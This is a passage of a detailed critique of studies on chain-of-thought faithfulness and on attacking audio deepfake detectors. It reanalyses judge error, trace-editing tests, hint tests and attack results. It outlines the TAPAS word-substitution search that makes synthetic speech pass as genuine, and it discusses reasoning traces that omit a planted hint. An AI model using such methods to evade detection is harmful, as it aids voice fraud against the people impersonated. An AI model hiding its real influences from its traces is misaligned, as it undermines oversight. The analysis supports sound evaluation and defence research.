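Young concludes that published rates are not comparable when they come from different classifiers, and the data support this well. The stronger claim, that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model, doesn't follow. Two classifiers can disagree about a trace because one checks whether it mentions a hint and the other checks whether it relies on the hint. Without human labels, we also can't tell how much of the gap between their rates comes from classification mistakes. Stance is a narrower concept than faithfulness, so judges with clear instructions should agree on it more often.

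Two classifiers can produce similar rates while disagreeing on many labels. For hints from grading code, 543 of the 2,829 labels differ, but the two rates differ by only 2.9 points because the disagreements in each direction nearly cancel. Young says that the choice of classifier barely matters here, but it matters to anyone who uses the labels to select individual traces.

The table also gives reason to doubt that a judge's bias will cancel out when the same judge scores clean and attacked runs. The gap between these two classifiers ranged from 43 points in one direction to almost 10 in the other depending on the type of text, which an attack can also change. Checking for this with a second judge is cheap, since labelling all 10,276 traces with Sonnet cost $48.99.

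### How judge errors distort a score

Suppose a judge assigns the wrong stance 5% of the time, whichever stance is correct. With two labels, every error turns agreement with the verdict into disagreement, or the reverse:

measured coherence = true coherence × (1 − error) + (1 − true coherence) × error

If true coherence is 95% and the judge mislabels 5% of both coherent and incoherent traces, measured coherence is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%. At a constant error rate, the measured change in coherence is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2 × error, which is 0.9 here. The first two rows below show this effect at two error rates. In the third, the error rate rises under attack.

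| True coherence, clean → attacked | Judge error, clean → attacked | Measured coherence | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 75% | 5% → 5% | 90.5% → 72.5% | −18 points |
| 95% → 75% | 20% → 20% | 77% → 65% | −12 points |
| 95% → 95% | 5% → 15% | 90.5% → 81.5% | −9 points |

A constant, symmetric error in the judge makes an attack look weaker than it is. An error rate that rises only on attacked traces is more dangerous, because it can make the reasoning appear to shift when it hasn't changed.

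The same arithmetic can test how fragile a published result is. Nguyen and colleagues found that average coherence fell from about 85% to 71% when they altered the sound. If the judge's error was 5% on clean traces and the attacks had no real effect on coherence, its error on attacked traces would have to be about 23% to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely for a judge that did so well on human-labelled traces, but a smaller rise in error could still explain part of the fall.

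Detecting a rise in the judge's error rate on attacked traces takes a fair number of labels. If people labelled one aspect of each of 100 clean and 100 attacked traces, a statistical test would detect a true rise from 5% to 15% only about two times in three.

A judge that errs more in one direction can create a false shift in coherence even if its error rates never change. Suppose it labels a tenth of the text that supports "fake" as "real" and makes no other mistakes. The model's reasons are evenly split between the two stances in both runs, and the attack changes every verdict from "fake" to "real". True coherence is 50% both times, but the judge labels 45% of the text "fake" and 55% "real", so measured coherence rises from 45% to 55%.

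### Correcting for known errors

If human labels reveal the judge's error rates, researchers can correct for them. *Sensitivity* here is the share of text supporting "fake" that the judge labels "fake". *Specificity* is the share of text supporting "real" that it labels "real". The standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is:

corrected share supporting "fake" = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

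The last row of the table shows a false shift. If every verdict in both runs were "fake", coherence would be the share of text supporting "fake".

- For the clean run, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and the corrected share is (0.905 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.9 = 95%.
- For the attacked run, both are 85%, and the corrected share is (0.815 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 95%.

The false shift disappears. If the researchers had instead measured the judge's error rates only on clean traces and used them to correct both runs, the attacked figure would have been 85%, and the false fall would have grown from 9 points to 10.

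When an attack changes verdicts, researchers should apply the correction separately to the clips labelled "fake" and those labelled "real", then recalculate coherence from the corrected shares. This also deals with the lopsided judge. To correct dissonance, they should measure the judge's error rates on wrong verdicts, since the traces behind those verdicts may be unusually hard to read. With more than two possible answers, or an "unclear" label, the correction requires a full table of how often the judge confuses each label with each of the others, instead of just two error rates.

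A small validation sample makes the corrected score less precise. Suppose people label 80 independent pieces of clean text as supporting "fake", and the judge labels 76 of them correctly. Its estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% interval from about 88% to 98%. Even if the specificity is known exactly, the corrected coherence for the clean run could be anywhere from 92% to an impossible 103%. The interval for a corrected score therefore has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. A poor judge makes the corrected score even less precise, because the formula divides by a smaller number. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, it divides by 0.6, which magnifies random variation in the measured share by two-thirds.

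The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Two people might disagree about whether "the recording is unusually clean" supports "fake", and the corrected score would then depend on whose labels the researchers used. Agreement with a second model can't replace human labels, because two models can make the same mistake. The correction can estimate how many traces the judge has mislabelled but not which ones, so a reviewer who relies on the judge to find contradictory traces will still miss some and check others needlessly.

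## Testing whether the trace reflects the input and the decision

Even a perfect judge reads only text, so it can establish that a trace kept its content under attack and supports the verdict, but not that the voice really lacks breaths or that the trace's comment about breathing influenced the label. Researchers can test whether a model detects breaths by asking it direct questions about recordings and comparing its replies with known answers. To test whether the comment influenced the label, they have to change the comment and see whether the label changes too.

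### Asking direct questions about the sound

Nguyen and colleagues use direct questions to calculate a *perception score*:

perception score for an aspect = correct answers about that aspect ÷ questions about that aspect

They sorted 2,621 expert-labelled samples into the six aspects. The samples came from two existing test sets, MMSU (2,252 clips, averaging about 6 seconds) and MMAU-Pro (369 clips, averaging about 17 seconds). For example, the model has to detect pauses and disfluencies in questions about hesitations, and compare speaking rates or estimate durations in questions about speed.

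The table shows the scores before and after the researchers trained the models to write six-part traces. Each average weights the six aspects equally.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Best aspect after | Worst aspect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.4% | 49.3% | Signs of life, 64.2% | Speed, 34.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 49.2% | 48.5% | Speed, 69.8% | Hesitations, 40.4% |
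| granite-3.3-8b | 46.0% | 45.0% | Hesitations, 56.8% | Tone and pitch, 35.1% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 43.5% | 41.7% | Signs of life, 62.2% | Hesitations, 22.1% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 42.5% | 37.8% | Signs of life, 45.8% | Speed, 27.0% |

The best average, 49.40%, came from Qwen2-Audio before this training. The scores after training matter more here because the trained models produced the traces. Those scores were 1.67 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

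Nguyen and colleagues don't report what guessing would score, so it is unclear how bad 49% is. If the questions had four options, guessing would score 25% and 49% would show a limited but real ability, but if they had two, 49% would be no better than guessing. Audio-Flamingo-3's 22.1% on hesitations is below the guessing score in either case, perhaps because the model favours a particular wrong option or words its answers in a way that the scoring rejects.

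### What coherence is worth when perception is weak

In the clean runs, granite-3.3-8b's comments on tone and pitch agreed with its verdict 88.6% of the time, but the model answered only 35.1% of direct questions about tone and pitch correctly. The high coherence between comments and verdict therefore gives a reader little reason to believe that the trace describes the pitch accurately.

The models did much better on verdicts than on perception. When writing out their reasons, the five models labelled between 95.6% and 98.2% of clips correctly on ASVspoof 2019, the standard deepfake test set that the researchers used for training. They may be relying on cues that don't appear in their traces, such as artefacts of the speech software used in that set. This would fit the drop in Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 98.2% to 37.2% on another collection, In The Wild. Missing breaths and flat pitch should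 help identify fakes in both sets, although the fakes in In The Wild may simply have more realistic breathing and pitch.

An investigator who wants to cite missing breaths as evidence therefore needs to check the recording.

### Testing perception on the attacked clips

The perception questions use different audio from the attack experiments. Each model therefore has one fixed score per aspect, which can't show whether noise made breaths harder to detect or whether a particular trace is accurate.

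The fixed scores also weaken an attempt to link perception to robustness. Nguyen and colleagues correlated the perception scores with changes in coherence and dissonance under attack. The strongest correlation, −0.727 (*p* < 0.001), was between the perception of speed and the change in coherence when the attack reworded the script. The *p*-values match calculations with 20 data points, one for each combination of five models and four voices, but those points contain only five different perception scores. With five independent models, a correlation of −0.727 would have a *p*-value of about 0.16. The perception of tone and pitch correlated with dissonance in opposite directions, at −0.566 for acoustic attacks and 0.602 for reworded scripts. The researchers suggest using some of these correlations to guide the training of future models, but the correlations are too fragile for that.

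A more direct test would be to ask the model the same questions about each clip in the experiment, both clean and attacked, and compare its replies with the claims in its trace.

| Direct answer | Claim in the trace | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | The model detected the feature and described it |
| Right | False | The model can detect the feature, but the trace doesn't reflect this |
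| Wrong | False | The model can't detect the feature in this clip |
| Wrong | True | The claim is a stock phrase or a lucky guess |

This test needs genuine recordings as well as synthetic ones. Otherwise, a model that always writes "no audible breaths" could be right about nearly every clip. People also have to label the clips again after the attack, because the right answer becomes "impossible to tell" if street noise covers the breathing.

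### Four edits to the trace

An accurate description may still have no effect on the verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits to test for an effect. The model answers again after each edit.

| Edit | If the verdict stays the same | If the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating: remove the end of the trace | The model didn't need the missing text | The missing text mattered, or the abrupt ending confused the model |
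| Paraphrasing: reword the trace | The exact wording probably carried no hidden information | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase altered the meaning |
| Adding a mistake: falsify one step and let the model continue | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it | The mistake influenced the verdict |
| Filler: replace the trace with meaningless text | The model didn't need the content | The content mattered, or the filler confused the model |

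The main experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. They summarised the results as an *area over the curve*, roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the cuts. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

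| Questions | Score, truncating | Score, adding a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its trace for algebra, but on easy science questions it would nearly always have given the same answer anyway. Traces can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. They often changed the model's answers to logic questions but raised accuracy by only 1 point, and they lowered accuracy on text completion.

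In one algebra question, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The mistake had clearly influenced the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that notices and corrects the mistake gets the same score as one that ignores the trace. Reading the rest of the model's reasoning can show which happened.

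The other edits tested two explanations for why traces improve accuracy. Replacing the trace with a string of dots gave no better accuracy than having no trace, so extra processing time alone didn't explain the improvement. Paraphrased traces gave almost the same accuracy as the originals, which is evidence that the improvement doesn't come from information hidden in the wording.

Larger models tended to depend less on their traces. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. These models are now old, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

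Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't verify that its traces were faithful. A model may also decide on an answer before writing a trace and still describe its reasons accurately. The edits can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness, but a trace that passes all four may still be unfaithful.

### Edited traces in two audio-language models

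Mousavi and colleagues applied all four edits to Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, using the same questions as in their tests with noise, silence and added speech. They measured how often the model kept its original answer. For the filler test, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the trace with "lorem ipsum" dummy text, in steps of 5%.

Paraphrasing the trace hardly changed the verdicts. Truncation, mistakes and filler changed them more often as the damage to the trace increased. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is generally faithful to the verdict but not always strongly grounded in the audio. An attack on such a model may therefore succeed by changing the trace. Even when a verdict follows from the trace, it can rest on sounds that aren't in the clip.

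The results are weaker evidence for faithfulness than for influence. If a trace ends with "so the animal is a dog", a model can copy the answer from that sentence without using the rest. Paraphrasing would keep the answer, while truncation would remove it first, so copying alone could produce much of the pattern that Mousavi and colleagues found. Lanham and colleagues noticed this problem in their paraphrasing test. Because their model almost always stated its answer near the end, they reworded only the beginning of each trace and let the model write the rest. For a deepfake detector, researchers could delete the concluding paragraph before editing the trace, then check whether the comments on the six aspects still influence the verdict.

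All four edits also give the model a trace that differs from the one it wrote. If the verdict follows the edited text, that shows a trace *can* influence the model, but in the original run the model may still have settled on the verdict before writing anything. Asking for a verdict without any trace helps test this, because a different verdict suggests that the reasoning had some effect.

### When altered reasoning moves a robot

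In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the trace from that of the input. They studied DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The model writes a short trace before each group of ten movements.

The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran ten simulated tasks in the same scene, with 600 attempts in each condition, and counted how many completed the original task.

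| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.3% |
| Original | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the original instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both. Supplying the right trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8), and success improved on all ten tasks. Every task used the same scene, so the robot couldn't have identified the task from the picture alone, and the trace must have influenced its movements.

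But the text didn't control the robot completely. Before running the last condition, the researchers predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the original 97.3%. It was 38 points below. The wrong instruction may have kept some influence, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted the robot. The researchers' method of inserting the trace also duplicated the markers at the start and end of the text, which may have had an effect.

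The trace's influence also depended on the task. In an earlier version of the simulation, swapping objects in the trace lowered performance by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene did more to determine the goal. A trace may likewise have less effect on a deepfake detector's answer when the sound makes that answer obvious.

A related experiment shows why a model that responds to edits in its trace doesn't necessarily need the trace. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, added heavy noise to the same model's camera images and compared its performance with the reasoning switched on and off. The difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). With a correct instruction, the robot apparently had enough information without the trace. When they attacked the images directly, larger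 changes in the trace went with larger changes in movement (correlation 0.44). The altered image could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the attack worked through the trace.

A researcher could answer that question for an audio attack by swapping traces between runs. In an invented example, the researcher removes the conclusions from the traces, pairs each version of a synthetic clip with each trace, and records how often the model answers "fake".

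| | Clean trace | Attacked trace |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 95% | 30% |
| Attacked audio | 85% | 20% |

Changing the trace lowers the share by 65 points, and changing the audio lowers it by 10, so the attack works mainly through the trace. If the two effects were reversed, the attack would be changing the verdict mostly without going through the trace. The researcher should insert the trace in the same way in all four conditions, including the two where audio and trace already match, to avoid the complication in the robot experiment.

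### Planting a known influence

A hint test changes the input and checks whether the trace mentions the change. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of the hint test that produced the 10,276 traces used earlier to compare classifiers. In each case, the model had switched to the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The researcher knows at least one likely cause of the new answer, which is an advantage over editing the trace.

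According to Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, the share of these traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its traces, compared with the 39% that Young cites from an earlier study. The newer test used more explicit hints, different judging criteria and possibly a different model version, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model became more faithful.

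Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Each model answered each version of a question only once, and answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero. One condition gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding text, and models switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%). Hints about the model's supposed earlier answer produced 650 switches in the same number of runs (10.9%). If about 3% of runs would have switched anyway, then in more than a quarter of those 650 cases the hint had no influence that the trace could have included. That could partly explain this hint's low acknowledgment rate of 35.5%. Rerunning each question several times without the hint would give a better estimate.

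A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a response that gives little more than a letter leaves out nearly all of the reasoning. An attack experiment should therefore score the internal reasoning and the final response separately.

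The false voice that Mousavi and colleagues added to their clips is close to an audio version of a hint. Researchers could select cases where the voice changed the verdict and count how many traces mention a voice stating the answer. A high count would show only that the traces reflect this influence. They could still omit others, such as a compression artefact that nobody planted.

### Removing concepts inside the model

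With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can test causes that the trace leaves out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with five text models of up to 9 billion parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down internal activity into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The test has four steps:

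1. Ask the model for an answer without reasoning, and record which features are active when it answers.
2. Ask again with reasoning, and record the active features at the same point.
3. Remove the features that were active both times from the model's activity in the run without reasoning.
4. Measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

The effect is the probability before removal minus the probability after it. Removing the shared features usually caused a large drop, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features caused almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Similar internal activity with and without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the shared concepts drive the answer.

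The test can't fully separate the model's reasons from its answer. Wang and colleagues included only cases where the model gave the same answer both times, and they measured activity at the point where it answers. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer itself, and removing those would lower the answer's probability whatever the model's reasons were.

Within each model family, the larger model scored higher on this test, whereas Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually depended less on their traces. These results are compatible because a large model might reach the same answer through the same concepts whether or not it writes anything. Removing the concepts would then have a large effect even if truncating the trace had none.

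Wang and colleagues also compared some of the influential features with the text of the traces and found that the traces did not always mention them. A developer who searched such a trace for the cause of an error could miss it even if every sentence in the trace were true.

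## What happened when audio deepfake detectors were attacked

In SARA, the experiment behind many of the scores above, Nguyen, Fleming and Le attacked five open audio-language models in two ways. Altering the sound of a clip reduced coherence by an average of 14.2 percentage points. Rewording the script that the speech software read aloud reduced it by only 3.9 points but fooled the models more often. They conclude that reworded scripts leave the reasoning coherent. But the models differed so much that neither average describes them well. A closer look at four of them also suggests that rewording moved their reasons further towards the wrong label than altering the sound did.

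### How the researchers trained the detectors

ASVspoof 2019 includes a real or fake label for each clip but no explanations, so the researchers needed another source of reasoning to train on. In the January 2026 version, Nguyen and Le had GPT-5 write a few thousand reasoning traces covering the six aspects. They trained Qwen2-Audio on these, had it write three new traces for every training clip, and kept the most consistent one. After three rounds they had 25,108 traces, 22,627 of them for fake clips. The later version started from traces by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100 that the researchers labelled themselves.

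This procedure may have affected the results in two ways. Qwen2-Audio wrote the final traces, so they suit that model better than the others, as Nguyen and Le acknowledge. There were also nine fake clips for every real one, so a model could learn to answer "fake" when the evidence was unclear. That tendency would look like robustness in any test where every clip is fake, such as the reworded-script test.

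The acoustic attacks came in three families:

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Background noise | White noise at 15 to 25 decibels below the speech, or recorded sounds such as wind, rain, breathing and coughing at 5 to 20 decibels below it |
| Timing | Speech 5% or 10% faster or slower, or a clip that starts up to two seconds late and wraps round to its beginning |
| Shape and space | Volume between half and double, fades over as much as half the clip, or an echo |

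Some of these changes alter the evidence itself. If the attack adds breathing to a synthetic clip and the model reports the breathing but still answers "fake", that accurate report lowers its coherence.

### How rewording a script fools a detector

The second attack comes from Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, who call it TAPAS. The attacker starts with a sentence that the detector recognises as synthetic when speech software reads it aloud, then searches for a better wording:

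1. Remove each word in turn, generate the speech again, and see how much more genuine the detector rates it. This shows which words matter most.
2. Starting with the most important word, try several substitutes and generate a new clip for each.
3. Reject any substitute that changes the part of speech or moves the sentence's embedding too far from the original.
4. Keep the substitute that the detector rates as most genuine, and go on to the next word.

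The attacker needs only the detector's scores, not access to its internal workings. When the researchers replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 transcripts, a detector called AASIST-2 misclassified at most 5.7% of the clips, but the full search reversed 58% to 67% of the detector's correct verdicts for the four voices later used in SARA.

The attack also worked on one of two commercial detectors. Its accuracy on 100 clips using an OpenAI voice fell from 95% to 32%. (The abstract gives the starting figure as 100%.) The other detector's results barely changed, partly because it tends to label everything fake, including genuine speech.

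In a re-creation of a scam that used Brad Pitt's voice, replacing a few words, including "hospital" with "convalescent", raised the detector's probability that one line was genuine from 0.2% to 62.4%. The replacements also changed "kidney" cancer to "liver" cancer in that line, so the check on meaning is loose. The right answer is still "fake", but a listener might notice the odd phrasing. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues did not test whether listeners notice, or whether similar wording makes detectors reject genuine speakers.

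Rewording fools detectors at least partly by changing how the clip sounds. Clips that differed more from the original in rhythm, length and frequencies were more likely to pass as genuine. The wording itself may also have an effect. *Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audio-language models fine-tuned only on audio tend to rely on shortcuts related to meaning.

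In the attack, more complex wording made a clip more likely to pass as real. One proposed explanation is that the fake clips in ASVspoof 2019 have more complex scripts than the real ones, which could teach detectors to associate wording with the label. But a detector that learned this should treat complex wording as a sign of a fake, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

SARA used one of these search methods, TextFooler, and generated the speech with four voices from Kokoro, a free text-to-speech program. The acoustic attacks, by contrast, used settings picked at random from fixed ranges. The higher success rate of reworded scripts may therefore be due as much to the search as to any special weakness the detectors have to changes in language.

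### Results when the sound changed

The table averages the three families of acoustic attack. (For Audio-Flamingo-3, the shifts are worked out from the five-model averages.)

| Model | Coherence, clean → attacked | Dissonance, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2% → 78.0% | 46.0% → 29.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 88.6% → 75.5% | 16.7% → 36.1% |
| granite-3.3-8b | 88.0% → 73.4% | 17.2% → 27.8% |
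| gemma-3n-E4B | 70.6% → 43.2% | 83.4% → 67.9% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Down about 8 points | Up about 5 points |

Coherence fell in all five models, by about 8 to 27 points. The most damaging family of attacks varied by model, with noise reducing coherence most in Phi-4, timing changes in Qwen2-Audio, and changes to shape and space in Gemma and Granite.

Dissonance rose in three models and fell in two, and the average rose by only about 0.6 points. That average does not support the claim that acoustic attacks make wrong verdicts more contradictory. The falls in Qwen2-Audio and Gemma are also hard to interpret, because the attacks greatly increased the number of wrong verdicts that the score covers.

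Nguyen and Le describe dissonance as a "silent alarm" that acoustic attacks set off and reworded scripts suppress, citing significantly higher dissonance under acoustic attacks than under reworded scripts (*p* < 0.001). But the two tests used different clips, and the gap existed before the attacks. Averaged over the four models in the January version, dissonance went from 41% on clean clips to 40% under attack in the acoustic test, and from 18% to 16% in the reworded-script test.

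### Results when the script changed

| Model | Attack success rate | Coherence, clean → attacked | Dissonance, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 31.5% | 87.9% → 80.6% | 2.8% → 9.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.6% | 89.5% → 69.0% | 34.5% → 33.4% |
| granite-3.3-8b | 51.8% | 85.4% → 67.0% | 22.1% → 9.9% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 82.8% | 64.0% → 86.9% | 12.6% → 11.2% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.0% | Up about 4 points | Down about 2 points |

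Coherence fell by 3.9 points on average, but the change varied widely between models. It fell by 20.5 points for Phi-4 and 18.4 for Granite, both larger falls than under the acoustic attacks. Gemma's coherence rose by 22.9 points, mostly because its verdicts changed to "real", which its reasons already supported. Without Gemma, the average fall would be about 10.6 points, so the claim that rewording preserves coherence depends heavily on that model.

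The voice mattered too. Rewording turned 20.5% of Phi-4's correct verdicts wrong with the British male voice and 94.7% with the American female one.

The researchers report an average shift in dissonance of −4.03 points, but the five rows in their table average about −1.9. The reported average may have omitted Qwen2-Audio, the only model whose dissonance rose, since the other four rows average close to −4.03. Neither average is very informative, because most of the fall comes from Granite.

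### How far the reasons moved towards the wrong label

The next table compares how the two attacks affected the reasoning itself. It shows the share of reasoning that supports the true label, calculated with the earlier formula from the detailed results in the January version. The share is calculated separately for each attack family and voice, then averaged. As before, this assumes that verdicts that were wrong before the attack stayed wrong.

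| Model | Sound changed: right verdicts | Sound changed: reasoning for the true label | Script changed: right verdicts | Script changed: reasoning for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97% → 53% | 86% → 58% | 99% → 68% | 87% → 54% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 89% → 48% | 81% → 61% | 92% → 46% | 87% → 52% |
| granite-3.3-8b | 82% → 41% | 76% → 47% | 98% → 62% | 85% → 36% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 77% → 39% | 86% → 65% | 76% → 15% | 45% → 20% |

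In all four models, attacks that changed the sound altered the reasoning less than the verdicts. The difference was clearest in Gemma, where 65% of the reasoning still supported the true label under attack but only 39% of the verdicts were correct. A reviewer could therefore do better by following Gemma's reasoning than its verdicts.

Rewording moved the reasoning further towards the wrong label than altering the sound did, again in all four models. The difference was small for Qwen2-Audio and Gemma (about 4 points each) and larger for Phi-4 (15 points) and Granite (about 20). Granite's reasoning deteriorated more than its verdicts. After rewording, 62% of its verdicts were still right, but only 36% of its reasoning supported them. This is worse for someone who reads the traces than the small average fall in coherence suggests.

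These shares inherit any mistakes by the stance classifier, and the comparison between attacks also mixes a targeted search with random settings.

Granite's figures for reworded scripts leave out the American male voice because the published results for that voice contradict each other. The table in the January version lists a clean accuracy of 40.5% and an attack success rate of 97.0%, which would make about 99% of verdicts wrong. The reasoning agreed with 89.7% of the wrong verdicts, so coherence would have to be at least 88%, but the table lists 68.5%. The accuracy and attack success figures are probably in each other's columns, because swapping them resolves the contradiction and makes both similar to the figures for the other three voices. If so, Granite's average attack success rate for reworded scripts is about 38%, not 51.8%.

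### Whether writing out reasons protects the model

The researchers ran every attack with reasoning on and off. In the January version, Nguyen and Le concluded that reasoning acts as a "shield" for Qwen2-Audio and Granite and a "tax" on Phi-4 and Gemma. In the later version, the researchers added Audio-Flamingo-3 and compared results with and without reasoning across all five models. Reasoning made acoustic attacks more successful (*p* = 0.0003). For reworded scripts, the average success rate was 71.75% without reasoning and 61.73% with it, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.27). One passage describes this as an increase, but the individual results show a decrease.

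The detailed results show where the January claim holds:

| Model | Success of acoustic attacks, reasoning off → on | Success of reworded scripts, off → on | Reworded clips still labelled "fake", off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 37% → 46% | 83% → 32% | 16% → 68% |
| granite-3.3-8b | 34% → 50% | 94% → 52% | 4% → 47% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 41% → 46% | 31% → 53% | 68% → 46% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 31% → 49% | 55% → 83% | 44% → 15% |

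Reasoning did not protect the models against acoustic attacks. Even Qwen2-Audio and Granite were easier to fool when they wrote out their reasons. Reasoning moved models in opposite directions only when scripts were reworded, and the split there was large. These opposing effects make the average in the later version non-significant (*p* = 0.27), so that result is not evidence that reasoning has no effect on reworded scripts.

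Nguyen and Le also report a significant shield effect for Qwen2-Audio and Granite as a group (*p* = 0.0027). If they grouped the models after seeing which way each model's results had moved, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test would mostly reflect how they chose the groups.

As with Audio-Flamingo-3, the attack success rates with and without reasoning are often calculated on very different sets of clips. Without reasoning, Granite correctly labelled only 0.5% of the clean American female clips, so its 100% attack success rate there is based on about 5 clips in every 1,000. The last column of the table avoids this problem by counting all the reworded clips, and it shows the same split.

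But reasoning may simply have made Qwen2-Audio and Granite more inclined to answer "fake" about anything. The reworded test can't rule this out because it contained no genuine recordings. On In The Wild, which does include genuine recordings, Qwen2-Audio scored 37.2% in both modes, which is consistent with it giving nearly every clip the same label.

Qwen2-Audio's results for the American male voice may include a copying error. Accuracy (98.9%) and attack success rate (52.1%) are identical in the two modes, while the results for the other three voices differ greatly between modes.

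Nguyen and Le attribute the split to how well each model perceives sound. Qwen2-Audio also generated the training traces, which is at least as good an explanation for its result but doesn't account for Granite's. Training several models on traces from different sources would help separate the two explanations.

Even without an attack, reasoning also tended to reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. Across five models and three other test sets, accuracy was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons and higher in 3. Gemma's accuracy fell the most, from 98.0% to 64.2% on ASVspoof 2021 and from 87.3% to 46.6% on the Fake Or Real set.

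### Detecting an attack from the trace

If attacks disturb the reasoning, the traces might reveal them even when the verdict is wrong. The attack classifiers that Nguyen, Fleming and Le trained on coherence, perception scores and confidence reached these F1 scores at best:

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 77.59% |
| Reworded scripts | 87.10% |
| Acoustic attacks | 76.97% |
| Traces from a different generator | 53.65% |

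F1 can be high for a useless classifier. If a share *p* of the runs are attacked, a classifier that always answers "attacked" has perfect recall and a precision of *p*, so:

F1 of always answering "attacked" = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

If there were equal numbers of clean and attacked runs, a guess made without any analysis would score 66.7%. The best acoustic result would be about 10 points better than that, and the result on a different generator would be 13 points worse.

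The share of attacked runs in the data, *p*, could change this comparison considerably. A classifier with any skill has a precision above *p*, and the least precise acoustic classifier had a precision of 62.06%. Assuming that classifier had some skill, at most about 62% of the acoustic runs were attacked. At that limit, always answering "attacked" would score 76.6%, almost as much as the best classifier. The limit is looser for reworded scripts, where every classifier had a precision above 81%. Attacked runs could be common enough there for always answering "attacked" to beat 87.10%. A score that doesn't depend on *p*, such as the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, would settle the comparison.

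The best acoustic classifier caught 82.26% of attacks with a precision of 72.33%. If the data had equal numbers of attacked and clean runs, that implies false alarms on about 31% of clean runs. At those rates, in a stream of 1,000 clips with 10 attacked, it would catch about 8 and raise about 312 false alarms.

#### Which features carry the signal

For acoustic attacks, lower coherence did predict an attack, and the effect was statistically reliable for nearly all the aspects. But the strongest feature in the regression was the model's confidence in its verdict, which isn't part of the trace. Its average effect was about six times that of the most useful coherence score. A classifier that used only confidence might do nearly as well as the full regression, and comparing the two would show how much the reasoning adds.

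The perception scores are fixed for each model, so the classifier can't use them to separate a model's clean runs from its attacked ones, only to identify which model wrote the trace. For reworded scripts, the perception scores for speed and for tone and pitch had clear positive effects (coefficients of 0.38 and 0.25), while coherence on recording quality had no detectable effect. Some of the apparent signal may therefore be differences between the five models' baselines. A classifier that relies on those baselines would have little basis for judging a sixth model.

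#### Clean audio is too easy a comparison

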